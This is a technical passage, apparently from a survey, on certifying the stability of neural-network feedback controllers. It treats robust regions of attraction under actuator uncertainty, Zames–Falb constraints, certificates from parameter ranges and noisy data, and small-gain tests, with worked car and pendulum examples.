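A wrong friction coefficient can invalidate a certificate, and most real plants also contain parts that no model describes exactly. Yin and colleagues' second example is a car that keeps its lane at 28 m/s (about 100 km/h). A neural network computes the steering angle of the front wheels, but the actuator may turn them by a slightly different angle, and the difference may depend on earlier commands as well as the current one. Their second theorem gives a region certified for every actuator whose error stays within a stated bound.

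### The known part and the unknown part

The analyst splits the plant into linear equations with known matrices and a perturbation Δ that contains everything else:

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + B₁q(k) + B₂u(k)

p(k) = Cx(k) + D₁q(k) + D₂u(k)

q = Δ(p)

The perturbation takes the signal p as input and returns the signal q. For the car, p is the steering command after clipping at the steering limit, and q is the actuator's error, so the wheels turn by p + q. Because the perturbation acts on whole signals and must be causal, q(k) may depend on all of p(0), …, p(k) but not on later values of p.

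The robust region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the loop converges to the equilibrium under every perturbation in the stated set.

### An error of at most ten per cent

The car's perturbation is a linear system that does not change over time, and its gain is at most 0.1. The energy of the error q is therefore at most 0.01 times the energy of the command p. The same is true of the energy up to any step N:

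0.01 (p(0)² + … + p(N)²) − (q(0)² + … + q(N)²) ≥ 0

This follows from causality. If we set the command to zero after step N, the errors up to step N stay the same, and the energy of all the errors is at most 0.01 times the energy of the shortened command. Leaving out the later errors can only reduce the error energy, so the bound also holds for the errors up to step N.

Suppose the actuator's error is a tenth of the previous command, q(k) = 0.1p(k−1). If the command is 1 at the first step and 0 at the second, the error is 0 and then 0.1. No sector allows the second error, because a sector requires zero error when the command is zero. The terms of the sum are 0.01 and −0.01, so the total is zero. For any sequence of commands, this actuator's sum up to step N is 0.01p(N)², which is never negative.

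Now suppose that the actuator still holds a command of 1 from before the first step. Its first error is then 0.1 even if the first command is 0, and the sum starts at −0.01. Yin and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that any internal state of the perturbation is zero at the start. The certificate therefore applies only if the car's steering has settled by then, which rules out a car that starts halfway through an evasive manoeuvre.

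An actuator in this set follows a sinusoidal command with 90% to 110% of its amplitude and a phase error of at most 5.7 degrees. The set excludes a delay of one time step, because the output would then be off by 2 at every step when the command alternates between +1 and −1. It also excludes an actuator that hardly responds to fast commands, because its relative error approaches 100% at high frequencies. To include such actuators, the analyst needs a filter that makes the error bound vary with frequency.

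### A filter that exists only in the computation

The filter takes p and q as inputs, has a state ψ of its own, and produces an output r:

ψ(k+1) = Fψ(k) + G₁p(k) + G₂q(k), with ψ(0) = 0

r(k) = Hψ(k) + J₁p(k) + J₂q(k)

The perturbation satisfies the time-domain IQC if, for a symmetric matrix M,

r(0)ᵀMr(0) + … + r(N)ᵀMr(N) ≥ 0 for every N ≥ 0

This is a hard IQC in the terms of the first section. The gain bound is a special case that needs no filter state. Here r consists of p and q, and M is diagonal with entries 0.01μ and −μ, where μ ≥ 0 is a multiplier.

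Adding a filter state allows further constraints. If Δ is linear and does not change over time, its response to a filtered command is the filtered error. The signals p(k) − 0.5p(k−1) and q(k) − 0.5q(k−1) therefore obey the same gain bound as p and q, and the filter only has to store p(k−1) and q(k−1). Without such filters, the constraint also admits nonlinear and time-varying errors of the same gain, so the certificate has to cover those too.

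### Theorem 2

Theorem 2 of Yin and colleagues combines the plant state x and the filter state ψ into an extended state ζ. It assumes that the equilibrium of the whole loop is at zero and that zero input to the perturbation gives zero output. The program then looks for a positive definite matrix P, a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 for every neuron and an allowed matrix M. With V(ζ) = ζᵀPζ, the decrease condition is

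V(ζ(k+1)) − V(ζ(k)) + r(k)ᵀMr(k) + Σ λᵢ(wᵢ − αᵢvᵢ)(βᵢvᵢ − wᵢ) < 0

for all values of ζ(k), w(k) and q(k) that are not all zero. Since ζ(k+1), r(k) and v(k) are linear in these variables, the condition is an LMI in P, M and the multipliers. In the notation of the previous section, it reads

T₁ᵀ(L + SᵀMS)T₁ + T₂ᵀQT₂ < 0

where L now contains the matrices of the extended system, T₁ produces ζ, q and u, and S computes r from them. The containment condition changes only in that zeros follow each row Wᵢ, because the network does not read the filter state.

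If both conditions hold, the equilibrium is stable for every perturbation that satisfies the IQC. The certified region is xᵀPₓx ≤ 1, where Pₓ is the block of P that multiplies x. This region lies inside the robust region of attraction. The program minimizes the trace of Pₓ.

### Why the proof adds up the steps

As in Theorem 1, the left side of the decrease condition is at most −ε|ζ(k)|² for some ε > 0. V fell at every step in Theorem 1, but here it can rise because the term r(k)ᵀMr(k) can be negative at some steps. V must be able to rise, since a delayed steering error may arrive when the car is exactly on course.

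Adding the inequality from step 0 to step N removes the difficulty. The IQC makes the sum of the r terms nonnegative, and the sectors do the same for the neurons, so

V(ζ(N+1)) ≤ V(ζ(0)) − ε(|ζ(0)|² + … + |ζ(N)|²)

V may rise and fall but never exceeds its starting value, and ζ converges to zero by the same summation argument as before.

The constraint must hold at every horizon because the local sectors are valid at step N+1 only if ζ(N+1) lies in the ellipsoid V ≤ 1. The summed inequality proves that ζ(N+1) lies there, using the sectors at steps 0 to N. If the sum were nonnegative only over infinite time, V could exceed 1 at some step. The neuron inputs might then leave their intervals, and the inequality that should bring V down again would no longer apply. *Robust Exponential Stability and Invariance Guarantees with General Dynamic O'Shea-Zames-Falb Multipliers* (Scherer, 2023) uses an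 intermediate kind of constraint, which adds to each finite sum a quadratic function of the filter's final state, called a terminal cost.

The filter state ψ is zero at the start, so V(ζ(0)) equals x(0)ᵀPₓx(0), and the certified region is the slice of the large ellipsoid at ψ = 0. Later the filter state is generally not zero, and x may leave the slice. For example, with one plant state and one filter state, let P have the rows (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1). The slice is the interval |x| ≤ 1, but the ellipse reaches x = 1.25 at ψ = −0.75. To bound how far the car can stray from its lane, an engineer therefore needs the projection of the ellipsoid onto the plant states, which is larger than the certified region.

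### The one-neuron loop with an uncertain actuator

The loop from the first section shows what the uncertainty costs. With an actuator error it becomes

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) + q(k), where u = −0.7 tanh(x) and q = Δ(u)

and the gain of Δ is again at most 0.1. Take V = x² and the sector [0.5, 1], which is valid for |x| up to 1.91. The expression to test is

(1.2x − 0.7w + q)² − x² + λ(w − 0.5x)(x − w) + μ(0.0049w² − q²)

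where 0.0049w² is 0.01u². For λ = 1.5 and μ = 10, its matrix in the variables x, w and q has the rows (−0.31, 0.285, 1.2), (0.285, −0.961, −0.7) and (1.2, −0.7, −9). The leading determinants are −0.31, 0.22 and −0.89. Their alternating signs mean that the matrix is negative definite, so the interval is certified for every such actuator.

Other choices of λ and μ extend the interval to |x| of about 3.14. Some pair works whenever the lower slope of the sector is above 0.2/0.63, or about 0.317, and tanh(x)/x falls to this value at that point. No larger interval is possible, because one of the allowed actuators always delivers 90% of the command, which gives the loop an equilibrium at about 3.14. The uncertain actuator therefore reduces the region of attraction from 3.49 to 3.14 on each side, and the certificate again covers all of it.

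### Linking a neuron's successive outputs

The extended state can also improve the description of the network. A sector constrains each step separately, so if a neuron's input stays at 1, the sector [0.5, 1] allows outputs of 1, then 0.5, then 1 again, even though a fixed function gives the same output each time. The off-by-one constraint uses slope bounds to exclude such sequences.

For a neuron with slopes in [m, 1], let

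a(k) = w(k) − mv(k) and b(k) = v(k) − w(k)

Both are zero at v = 0, and neither decreases when v increases. The constraint is

a(0)b(0) + a(1)(b(1) − b(0)) + … + a(N)(b(N) − b(N−1)) ≥ 0 for every N

It holds because the points (b(k), a(k)) lie on a curve through the origin that never falls. Let G(k) be the area between this curve and the horizontal axis from 0 to b(k). This area is never negative. Between b(k−1) and b(k), a(k) is the curve's greatest height if b rises and its smallest if b falls. Either way, a(k)(b(k) − b(k−1)) is at least G(k) − G(k−1). These differences add up to G(N), so the sum of the terms a(k)(b(k) − b(k−1)) cannot be negative.

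With m = 0, the sequence 1, 0.5, 1 gives the terms 0, 0.25 and −0.5. The sum is −0.25 after three steps, so the constraint excludes the sequence.

The filter for this constraint must store b(k−1), which adds one state per neuron. For a plant with four states, a network with 64 neurons, and an actuator constraint that needs no filter state, P grows from a 4-by-4 matrix with 10 unknowns to a 68-by-68 matrix with 2,346. Yin and colleagues accept the longer computation to get a larger region.

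### The lane-keeping experiment

The car's four states are its distance from the lane edge, its heading error, and the rates of change of both. The car has a mass of 1,670 kg, and the model uses a time step of 0.02 seconds. Without steering, a car that points 0.01 rad away from the lane direction drifts sideways at 0.28 m/s and does not come back. The global sector therefore fails, as it did in the one-neuron loop.

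Yin and colleagues again used policy gradient to train a network with two layers of 32 tanh neurons. During training they drew a new road curvature at every step, and the tightest possible curve had a radius of 200 m. The certificate is for a straight road, where the equilibrium is at zero, as Theorem 2 requires, and the sectors need no offset. The steering limit is π/6, or 30 degrees.

They solved the program once with local sectors alone and once with the off-by-one constraint added. The first two rows below are for a first-layer half-width of 0.6.

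| | Sectors only | Sectors and off-by-one |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of Pₓ | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Determinant of Pₓ⁻¹ | 3.2 × 10⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁶ |
| Largest feasible half-width | 0.67 | 1.4 |

The volume is proportional to the square root of the determinant, although Yin and colleagues call it proportional to the determinant itself. The determinant grew by a factor of 3.4, so the volume grew by a factor of about 1.85. In four dimensions, this is an average growth of 17% in each direction. Unlike the trace, the volume ratio does not depend on the units of the states.

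The change in the feasible half-width is larger. At a half-width of 0.67 the lower slope of the first-layer sectors is 0.87, and at 1.4 it is 0.63, so with the off-by-one constraint the program stays feasible with much looser sectors. The volumes do not fully reflect this because both were computed at a half-width of 0.6. Each method might give a larger ellipsoid at a half-width chosen for it.

The trace also gives a minimum size for the ellipsoid. No eigenvalue of Pₓ exceeds 2.9, so the ellipsoid contains every state within 1/√2.9, or 0.59, of the origin. This includes a heading error of 0.58 rad, or 33 degrees, with the other states at zero. The linear car model is no longer realistic at such angles. It assumes that the tyre forces grow in proportion to the steering angle, and at the 30-degree limit it predicts a sideways acceleration of 39 m/s², four times gravity. In the outer part of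 the certified region, the certificate therefore applies only to the model, since the ten per cent allowance for the actuator was not meant to cover sliding tyres.

### Constraints with a longer memory

The off-by-one constraint is the simplest dynamic member of a family called Zames–Falb multipliers, which relate a neuron's output to its inputs at several other times. According to *On the Necessity and Sufficiency of the Zames-Falb Multipliers for Bounded Operators* (2020), O'Shea introduced these multipliers, and Zames and Falb formalized them. The same paper describes them as the most general known class of time-invariant multipliers for fixed functions that never decrease.

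*Linear systems with neural network nonlinearities* (Pauli, Gramlich and colleagues, 2021) applies the acausal version to loops with neural networks. Acausal constraints also relate an output to later inputs. The filter does this without prediction by storing the output until the later input arrives. The main theoretical step is to write these constraints in a hard form, so that they can be used in a Lyapunov proof with local sectors.

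A filter with a memory of d steps stores d inputs and d outputs for each neuron. With d = 1 and 64 neurons, it has 128 states, and P for a four-state plant has 8,778 unknowns. The constraints add more unknowns. For two layers of 32 neurons and d = 1, the formulas of Pauli and colleagues give the following counts.

| Constraint | Unknowns |
|---|---|
| Sectors, one multiplier per neuron | 64 |
| Sectors, one full matrix for all neurons | 8,256 |
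| Sectors and slopes, one full matrix | 32,896 |
| Zames–Falb, each neuron separately | 192 |
| Zames–Falb, neurons linked within a layer | 6,144 |
| Zames–Falb, all neurons linked | 12,288 |

The last two rows require identical activation functions. If a network has biases, its neurons rest at different points on the activation curve, so the shifted functions are no longer identical. For networks without biases, such as the pendulum controller, the analysis can use the links between neurons that the two-neuron example in the first section needed. An analyst can start with the small classes and move to larger ones if the region is too small and there is enough computing power.

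Slope and sector bounds leave out useful information about ReLU. In *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks*, Grönqvist and Rantzer (2022) point out that work on neural networks had used only a small fraction of the known techniques for deriving IQCs, and they add new constraints for ReLU and leaky ReLU.

Some plants allow a much simpler test. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2025) considers continuous-time loops in which the input and output matrices of the nonlinear part have no negative entries. If the loop matrix at the lower edge of the sector has no negative entries off its diagonal, and the loop at the upper edge is stable, then one LMI for the upper edge gives a Lyapunov function for the whole sector. The car does not meet these conditions in its usual coordinates, because a positive heading error produces a negative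 angular acceleration.

### Gain and phase margins

Aviation regulators measure robustness by gain and phase margins. The gain margin is how much stronger or weaker the control signal can become before the loop is unstable, and the phase margin is how far the signal's oscillations can shift in time. A loop with large gain and phase margins can still become unstable if gain and phase both change slightly at the same time. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, therefore certify a disk margin, which allows for simultaneous changes in both.

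In its symmetric form, the disk margin multiplies the control signal by

(1 + δ/2) / (1 − δ/2)

where δ is any complex number smaller than α in magnitude, and may differ from one frequency to another. The proof treats δ as a perturbation of gain at most α, using the continuous-time version of the inequality for the steering actuator. The value α = 0.353 lets the gain vary between 0.70 and 1.43 times its nominal value, about 3 dB either way, or the phase by 20 degrees. This is a wider range than the car's 90% to 110% and 5.7 degrees. For a given controller, the analyst can repeat the test with different values of α to find the largest one that it satisfies.

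Junnarkar and colleagues require this margin when training a controller for a simulated cart that carries a flexible rod. The controller is a recurrent network with two internal states and 16 tanh neurons. Its average reward over three runs was about 2,250 out of a possible 4,000. A linear controller with the same guaranteed margin reached about 1,500, and two networks without a guarantee reached about 3,000.

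The guarantee is for a rigid rod, but the training simulations use the flexible one. The margin does not cover this difference. With the masses in the model, very fast forces move the tip of the flexible rod about an eighth as far as the rigid model predicts, and in the opposite direction, which is far outside the margin's range of 0.70 to 1.43. This does not make the loop unstable, but the only evidence that it is stable with the flexible rod comes from simulation.

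### A controller that does not update at every step

In a networked system, the sensor may send the state to the controller only occasionally, and the last control input stays in effect between transmissions. Near zero, the one-neuron loop without actuator error behaves like x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u, where u is −0.7 times the last transmitted state. If the sensor transmits every third step, each transmitted state is −0.82 times the previous one, and the loop converges. If it transmits every fourth step, the factor is −1.68 and the loop diverges.

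*Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* replaces the fixed schedule by a rule. At each check, the trigger computes

β = ε₁|x − x*|² + ε₂|x̂ − x*|² − |x − x̂|²

where x is the present state, x̂ is the last transmitted one, and the squares carry weight matrices. A large difference between x and x̂ makes β negative. The rule does not react to β alone. It also keeps a reserve, which starts positive, loses a fixed fraction at each check and then has β added to it. Good behaviour therefore builds up a reserve that permits a larger deviation later, and the sensor transmits when the reserve plus a multiple of β becomes negative. In a second version, the trigger calculates the next transmission time in advance, so nothing has to monitor the state in the meantime.

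The plant in this method may contain a perturbation described by an IQC, as in Theorem 2. The terms of the sum have weights ρ⁻²ᵏ, with ρ between 0 and 1, so later terms count more when ρ is below 1. For ρ = 0.9, the weight at step 10 is about 8.2. The stability proof adds looped functions to the Lyapunov function. These vanish at the transmission times, so they do not affect the comparison between one transmission and the next. The semidefinite program computes the trigger parameters and the ellipsoid together, because less frequent transmission generally means a smaller certified region.

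### Staying close to a trusted loop

A region of attraction does not tell an engineer how well the loop behaves on its way to the equilibrium. Zenati and Aouf (2026), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach*, compare the uncertain loop with a linear reference loop whose behaviour the engineer already trusts. Both start from the same known state. The analysis models the difference between them, with IQCs for the plant's nonlinearity and for part of the network's training error. The result is a number γ such that

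‖y − ŷ‖ < γ √(‖d‖² + ‖x̂‖²)

where y and ŷ are the outputs of the real and the reference loop, d is the reference signal, x̂ is now the reference loop's state, and each norm is the square root of the signal's energy.

The first test is a robot arm with a network of 13 tanh neurons, for which the paper reports γ = 0.04009. The paper then draws a band around the reference trajectory and concludes that the arm stays inside it at all times. This does not follow, because a bound on energy does not limit the error at any single moment. If the square root on the right-hand side of the bound is 1, the bound permits an error of 1 rad that lasts for 1.6 milliseconds. A separate theorem in the paper bounds the largest momentary error, and a band should use that bound.

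The value of γ is also doubtful. According to the derivatives that Zenati and Aouf print for the trained network, its torque near rest is 11.21 times the angle and pushes the arm away from rest. Gravity pulls the arm back with a torque of only 10 times the angle, so the arm would not settle, and its output could not stay within 4% of the reference. The printed numbers cannot all be correct. A misprint or an unstated scaling of the signals may explain the conflict.

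The second test is a simulated Mars landing with a network of three layers of 40 neurons. γ is between 0.099 and 0.199 for the three position coordinates and between 0.012 and 0.024 for the velocities. In 100 descents that started more than 8 km from the target in one horizontal direction and about 4 km in the other, the lander missed by up to 170 m in the first direction and 460 m in the second. The larger miss is in the direction with the larger γ, as Zenati and Aouf expected. Here too, however, γ limits the energy of the error over the descent, not the error at touchdown.

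## A plant known only through parameter ranges or measured data

The certificates so far need the plant's matrices A and B, even when they allow for an actuator error of bounded gain. Engineers often know less, perhaps only a tolerance for each physical parameter or a short record of how the plant responded to some inputs. Zhang and Xu certify a known network for every plant within given parameter ranges, and Zhang and colleagues certify one for every plant that fits such a record. Both methods start from Theorem 1 of Yin and colleagues.

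### A range for every matrix entry

Zhang and Xu assume lower and upper bounds on each entry of A and B. The network outputs zero at the zero state, so the origin is an equilibrium for every plant in the range. They must then find one matrix P and one set of multipliers that work for all these plants.

The decrease condition of Theorem 1 contains products such as AᵀPA, so it is quadratic in the plant's entries. By the Schur complement, it is equivalent to requiring that the matrix with block rows

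(T₂ᵀQT₂ − diag(P, 0), T₁ᵀ[A B]ᵀP) and (P[A B]T₁, −P)

be negative definite, with T₁, T₂ and Q as before. A and B now enter linearly. Every plant in the range is a weighted average of corner plants, in which each entry sits at its lower or upper limit. The large matrix is the same weighted average of its values at the corners, and an average of negative definite matrices is negative definite. It is therefore enough to impose the condition at all corners, with the same P and multipliers. The containment condition involves only P and the first-layer weights, so it does not change.

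The friction coefficient of the pendulum, for which different papers give 0.05 and 0.5 Nms/rad, shows what this can do. Friction affects only the factor that multiplies ω(k) in the speed equation, which is 0.973 for the lower value and 0.733 for the higher. Neither of the two functions V in the pendulum section works at both values, but

V = 40θ² + 8θω + ω²

does, for the controller u = −0.7 tanh(2θ + 0.3ω) and the sector [0.76, 1]. As with the sine in the pendulum section, it is enough to check four combinations of extreme values, here of the friction factor and the neuron's output-to-input ratio, and V falls at all four. With a half-width of 1, the certified region is V ≤ 8.57. A pendulum released from rest at up to 0.46 rad converges whichever friction value is right, compared with 0.49 rad for the earlier ellipse, which assumed 0.05.

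The certificate also holds if the friction changes from one step to the next, because V falls at every step for every value in the range. This is useful if parameters drift, but it makes the test stricter than necessary for a plant whose parameters are unknown but constant.

### Avoiding the corners

With n states and m inputs, there can be 2^(n(n+m)) corners, which is 64 for a pendulum and about a million for a plant with four states and one input. Entries known exactly reduce the number. Checking such a condition over a range of matrices is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely to exist.

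Zhang and Xu therefore derive cheaper conditions that imply the corner conditions. Suppose an entry differs from its midpoint by f, with |f| ≤ r. It contributes a term 2fpq to the quadratic form, where p and q are linear in the state and neuron variables, and

2fpq ≤ γr²p² + q²/γ for every γ > 0

The right side no longer contains f, so one inequality covers the whole range of the entry, and the solver chooses γ. The paper gives three versions and proves that they are feasible in exactly the same cases. For two states and 64 neurons, they have 203, 137 and 2,549 unknowns, so there is little reason to use the larger two unless an engineer needs the extra variables for another purpose.

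The conditions that need less computation lose some information by replacing the product of B and the network's output weights with a separate range for each entry. This treats a weak motor as if it could weaken each neuron's contribution by a different amount.

The first test uses the pendulum network of Yin and colleagues with a torque limit of 0.7 Nm, a first-layer half-width of 0.1 and a rod length between 0.49 and 0.51 m. The corner conditions certify an area of 1.561 rad²/s in 3.0 seconds of computing time. The smallest of the less computationally demanding conditions certifies 1.560 rad²/s in 0.5 seconds.

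Both areas include plants that cannot exist. A longer rod reduces the effects of both gravity and the motor on the angular acceleration, so the torque that balances one radian of tilt in the linear model varies only between 0.72 and 0.75 Nm. Separate ranges for the matrix entries also allow a strong effect of gravity with a weak effect of the motor, which triples the width of the torque range, to between 0.69 and 0.78 Nm.

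The second test is a row of carts connected by springs and dampers, with stiffness and damping each uncertain by 5%. The networks imitate a model predictive controller and have two layers, with 8 neurons per layer for one or two carts and 16 per layer for three or four. The table compares the corner conditions with the smallest of the conditions that need less computation.

| Carts | States | Time, corners (s) | Time, cheaper (s) | Volume, corners | Volume, cheaper |
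|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.103 | 0.098 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.153 | 0.142 | 288.9 | 288.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 673.4 | 0.169 | 2,051 | 2,036 |
| 4 | 8 | over 3 hours | 0.320 | none | 22,473 |

The condition that takes less computation loses less than 1% of the volume in every case where both computations finished. This is encouraging, but the ranges are narrow, and the loss might be larger for parameters that vary by half their value.

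### A record in place of a model

Zhang and colleagues drop the parameter ranges and use a record of states x(0), …, x(T) and inputs u(0), …, u(T−1). They arrange it in three matrices:

X₋ = [x(0), …, x(T−1)], U₋ = [u(0), …, u(T−1)], X₊ = [x(1), …, x(T)]

For a linear plant without noise, X₊ = AX₋ + BU₋. The method requires the matrix formed by stacking X₋ on U₋ to have rank n + m, where n is the number of states and m is the number of inputs. It also requires a record of exactly T = n + m steps, so this matrix is square and invertible.

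Any state x and input u are then a combination of the recorded ones, x = X₋g and u = U₋g for some vector g. Because the plant is linear, the next state is the same combination of the recorded next states, X₊g. The change in V is therefore

gᵀ(X₊ᵀPX₊ − X₋ᵀPX₋)g

which contains no A or B. The sector terms also need only x, u and the outputs of the other neurons, so the whole decrease condition can use g in place of x and u. This is why the method needs a last layer with an identity weight matrix, which makes u itself a neuron output. The new condition has the same size and the same unknowns as the one in Theorem 1, and it holds for exactly the same P and multipliers.

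Without noise, however, the record determines A and B completely. Suppose the one-neuron loop starts at 2. The states are 2, 1.725 and 1.413, and the inputs are −0.675 and −0.657. If the plant is x(k+1) = ax(k) + bu(k), then

1.725 = 2a − 0.675b

1.413 = 1.725a − 0.657b

and the solution is a = 1.2 and b = 1. An engineer could compute these numbers and apply Theorem 1 directly. Zhang and colleagues present the noise-free result mainly as a foundation for the noisy one.

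In an earlier paper, *Model-Free Verification for Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2023) derived a stability condition from noise-free data, with records allowed to be longer than n + m steps. Their theorem has no containment condition, so it proves local stability without giving a certified region. They also test from data whether the state stays in a given safe set. *Data-Driven Stable Neural Feedback Loop Design* (2024) adds data-based stability conditions to the network's training.

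### All plants that fit a noisy record

With noise, each recorded step satisfies x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + e(k), where e(k) is unknown. Zhang and colleagues collect the noise of all steps in a matrix E and assume that

EQEᵀ < R

for known positive definite matrices Q and R. A plant (A, B) fits the record if the leftover X₊ − AX₋ − BU₋ is an allowed noise matrix. Many plants usually do, and the true one is among them if the noise bound is correct.

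The certificate has to hold for every noise matrix E that the noise bound allows. The measured next states X₊ include this noise, so the decrease condition uses X₊ − E in place of X₊. The S-procedure combines this condition and the noise bound into one LMI with one additional multiplier, γ. For the pendulum, the matrix grows by only four rows and columns. If the noise bound R shrinks to zero, the condition becomes the noise-free one.

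The test uses the linearized pendulum with the same network and torque limit. The pendulum has two states and one input, so the record has three steps, or 0.06 seconds of motion. The noise bound uses Q = I and R = 5 × 10⁻⁷ I, which limits the norm of E to about 0.0007. Noise reduces the certified area by about 20%, from 1.7601 to 1.4165 rad²/s.

That is a large loss for so little noise. An angle sensor with 4,096 positions per turn has rounding errors of up to 0.00077 rad, which exceeds the allowance for the entire record. The noise model covers disturbances that act on the plant and assumes that the recorded states are exact, so strictly it does not describe sensor errors. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (2021) bounds reachable sets using the set of models consistent with the data, and it also handles measurement noise.

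The proof requires a square data matrix, so the theorem does not apply to longer records, which would normally reduce the effect of noise. Zhang and colleagues leave removing this restriction to future work.

### Data from a loop that works well

The rank condition is hardest to meet when the controller already keeps the plant near its equilibrium. A smooth network is almost linear there, so the recorded input is nearly a fixed linear function of the recorded state. The data then show how the plant and controller behave together, but give little information about how the plant would respond to a different input.

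The table shows this effect in the one-neuron loop, using three records of two steps each and the pendulum's noise bound, e(0)² + e(1)² < 5 × 10⁻⁷. The last column gives the largest |x| that any certificate could reach, because beyond it at least one plant that fits the record does not converge.

| Inputs in the record | Start | Uncertainty of a | Uncertainty of b | Limit of certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
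| From the network | 2 | ±0.004 | ±0.012 | 3.46 |
| From the network | 0.1 | ±6.3 | ±9.1 | 0.49 |
| 0, then 0.1 | 0.1 | ±0.007 | ±0.011 | 3.34 |

The true limit is 3.49. The record that starts at 2 is informative because tanh bends noticeably there. In the record that starts at 0.1, the inputs are −0.698 and −0.699 times the states, so the rank condition holds only by a tiny margin. One plant that fits this second record has a = 7.5 and b = 10.1. It behaves almost like the real plant while the controller is nearly linear, but diverges once tanh flattens. The record still determines a − 0.7b, which governs the loop near zero, to within 0.02. Separate ranges for a and b would lose this information, so here the set of plants that fit the data is much better than a box around it.

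In the last record, setting the inputs by hand for two steps removes the problem. The proof allows this because it requires only that the recorded inputs acted on the plant, whatever their source. Zhang and colleagues point out that suitable experiments on the plant without its controller can supply a record of minimum length. However, their pendulum data come from the closed loop, and they do not report the record's initial state. The 20% loss therefore applies to one record, and another initial state could give a very different figure.

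### The real pendulum is not covered

Both methods assume a linear plant, and both pendulum tests use the linearized model. For a real pendulum at angle θ, the linear model mispredicts the speed after one step by 0.392(θ − sin θ). Above about 0.22 rad (13 degrees), this error alone exceeds the noise allowance, so data recorded at those angles may fit a set of linear plants that excludes the real pendulum's linearization.

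A record from smaller angles would avoid this, but the certificate would still not cover the real pendulum. The noise bound applies only to the recorded steps. The certificate proves that a linear plant converges when it runs without noise, and the certified region may include angles at which the sine is not close to linear. To cover the sine, the analyst would have to add it as a separate component with its own sector, as Yin and colleagues do.

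*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) accounts for the nonlinear dynamics directly and designs a neural controller together with a neural Lyapunov function. It notes that verification over the whole state space is undecidable for plants with sines or controllers with tanh, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case.

### A plant model that is itself a network

Engineers also use data to train a neural network as a model of a nonlinear plant. Shah and Cortés (2025), in *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops*, design controllers for models of the form

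z(k+1) = A₀z + B₀u + D(z ⊗ u) + φ(u) + Ψ(u)z

where z ⊗ u contains all products of a state and an input, and φ and Ψ are trained networks with fixed weights. The networks are now on the plant's side of the loop, but the inequalities are the familiar ones. Slope bounds describe the activation functions. In the products, Shah and Cortés treat the state as an uncertain factor, which they can bound only while the state remains in a chosen region around the equilibrium. An LMI then gives the controller and an ellipsoid zᵀP⁻¹z ≤ 1 that has to lie inside that region.

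Shah and Cortés give an example with four states and two inputs. Two ReLU networks, each with two hidden layers of ten neurons, approximate the functions eᵘ − 1 and u³/(1 + u²). In simulation, the controller performs better than one that ignores both functions. However, the reported size of the certified region is doubtful. The certified ellipsoid must fit in the chosen region, a ball of radius 0.08. The eigenvalues of P are the squared semi-axes of the ellipsoid, so the trace of P can be at most 4 × 0.08² = 0.0256. The reported trace is 0.1959, which requires a semi-axis of at least 0.22.

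Even with consistent numbers, the proof would apply to the model with its ReLU networks, because no term in it accounts for the difference between the networks and the functions they approximate. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) includes such a term for a continuous-time plant. If the model's error is at most δ everywhere in a region, and the slope of V there is at most L, then

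rate of change of V on the plant ≤ rate of change of V on the model + Lδ

The controller therefore has to make V decrease on the model faster than otherwise required, by a margin of Lδ. It cannot do this at the equilibrium, where the slope of V is zero and no input changes V. With a fixed margin, one can thus show that the state comes close to the equilibrium, but showing that it converges to the equilibrium requires a model error that vanishes there.

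Finding δ is harder because it must bound the worst error in the region, while training yields only an estimate of the average error. A model with a small average error can still be badly wrong in a few places. A larger network might reduce the error, but *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) warns that it can also have larger Lipschitz constants, which reduce the amount of error the stability proof allows. Which effect is larger for a given network is still an open question.

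## Certificates that use only a bound on the controller's gain

The certificates so far describe the network neuron by neuron, so the semidefinite program grows with the network. The controller can instead be described by a single number, its Lipschitz constant L. The small-gain theorem uses L to give a stability test whose size does not depend on the network's depth.

### The small-gain theorem

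Write ‖x‖ for the square root of |x(0)|² + … + |x(N)|², the energy of the state up to some step N. Suppose that the plant satisfies

‖x‖ ≤ g‖u‖ + c

for every input, where g is its L2 gain and c depends only on the starting state. If the controller outputs zero at the zero state, then |u(k)| ≤ L|x(k)| at every step. It follows that ‖u‖ ≤ L‖x‖, and therefore

‖x‖ ≤ gL‖x‖ + c

If gL is below 1, this gives ‖x‖ ≤ c/(1 − gL). The bound does not depend on N, so the energy stays finite however long the loop runs, and the state converges to zero.

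The argument depends only on the size of the control input, not its sign. Take the plant x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + u(k), whose gain is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. With u = −0.7 tanh(x), the state at least halves in magnitude at every step. With u = +0.7 tanh(x), a small nonzero state grows and settles near 1.14 or −1.14. Both controllers have the Lipschitz constant 0.7, so gL = 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 and both fail the test.

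When the system has several states, a single Lipschitz constant also doesn't show how strongly the controller responds to each one. A network that responds strongly to position and weakly to speed can have the same constant as one that does the opposite. Separate bounds on the partial derivatives keep some of this information.

### Moving part of the controller into the plant

A plant that is unstable by itself always fails the test. The controller u = 0 satisfies every Lipschitz bound, so the test would have to prove that the plant settles without any control. It therefore cannot certify anything about the loop from the first section, x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − 0.7 tanh(x(k)). Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) write the small-gain condition as an LMI in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*. The LMI has the same limitation because one of its blocks requires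 AᵀPA − P + I to be negative definite, which is possible only if A is stable.

The remedy is to split the controller into a linear part and a remainder, and to count the linear part as part of the plant. Near zero the network behaves like −0.7x, so write

u = −0.7x + r(x), where r(x) = 0.7(x − tanh(x))

The new plant is x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + r, which is stable and has gain 2, so the loop passes the small-gain test if the gain of r is below 0.5. The ratio r(x)/x is 0.7(1 − tanh(x)/x), which is below 0.5 when tanh(x)/x is above 2/7, or |x| is below about 3.49. The state cannot leave this range, because each step multiplies its magnitude by less than 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. After the split, the small-gain test therefore certifies the whole region of attraction, as the local sector condition did.

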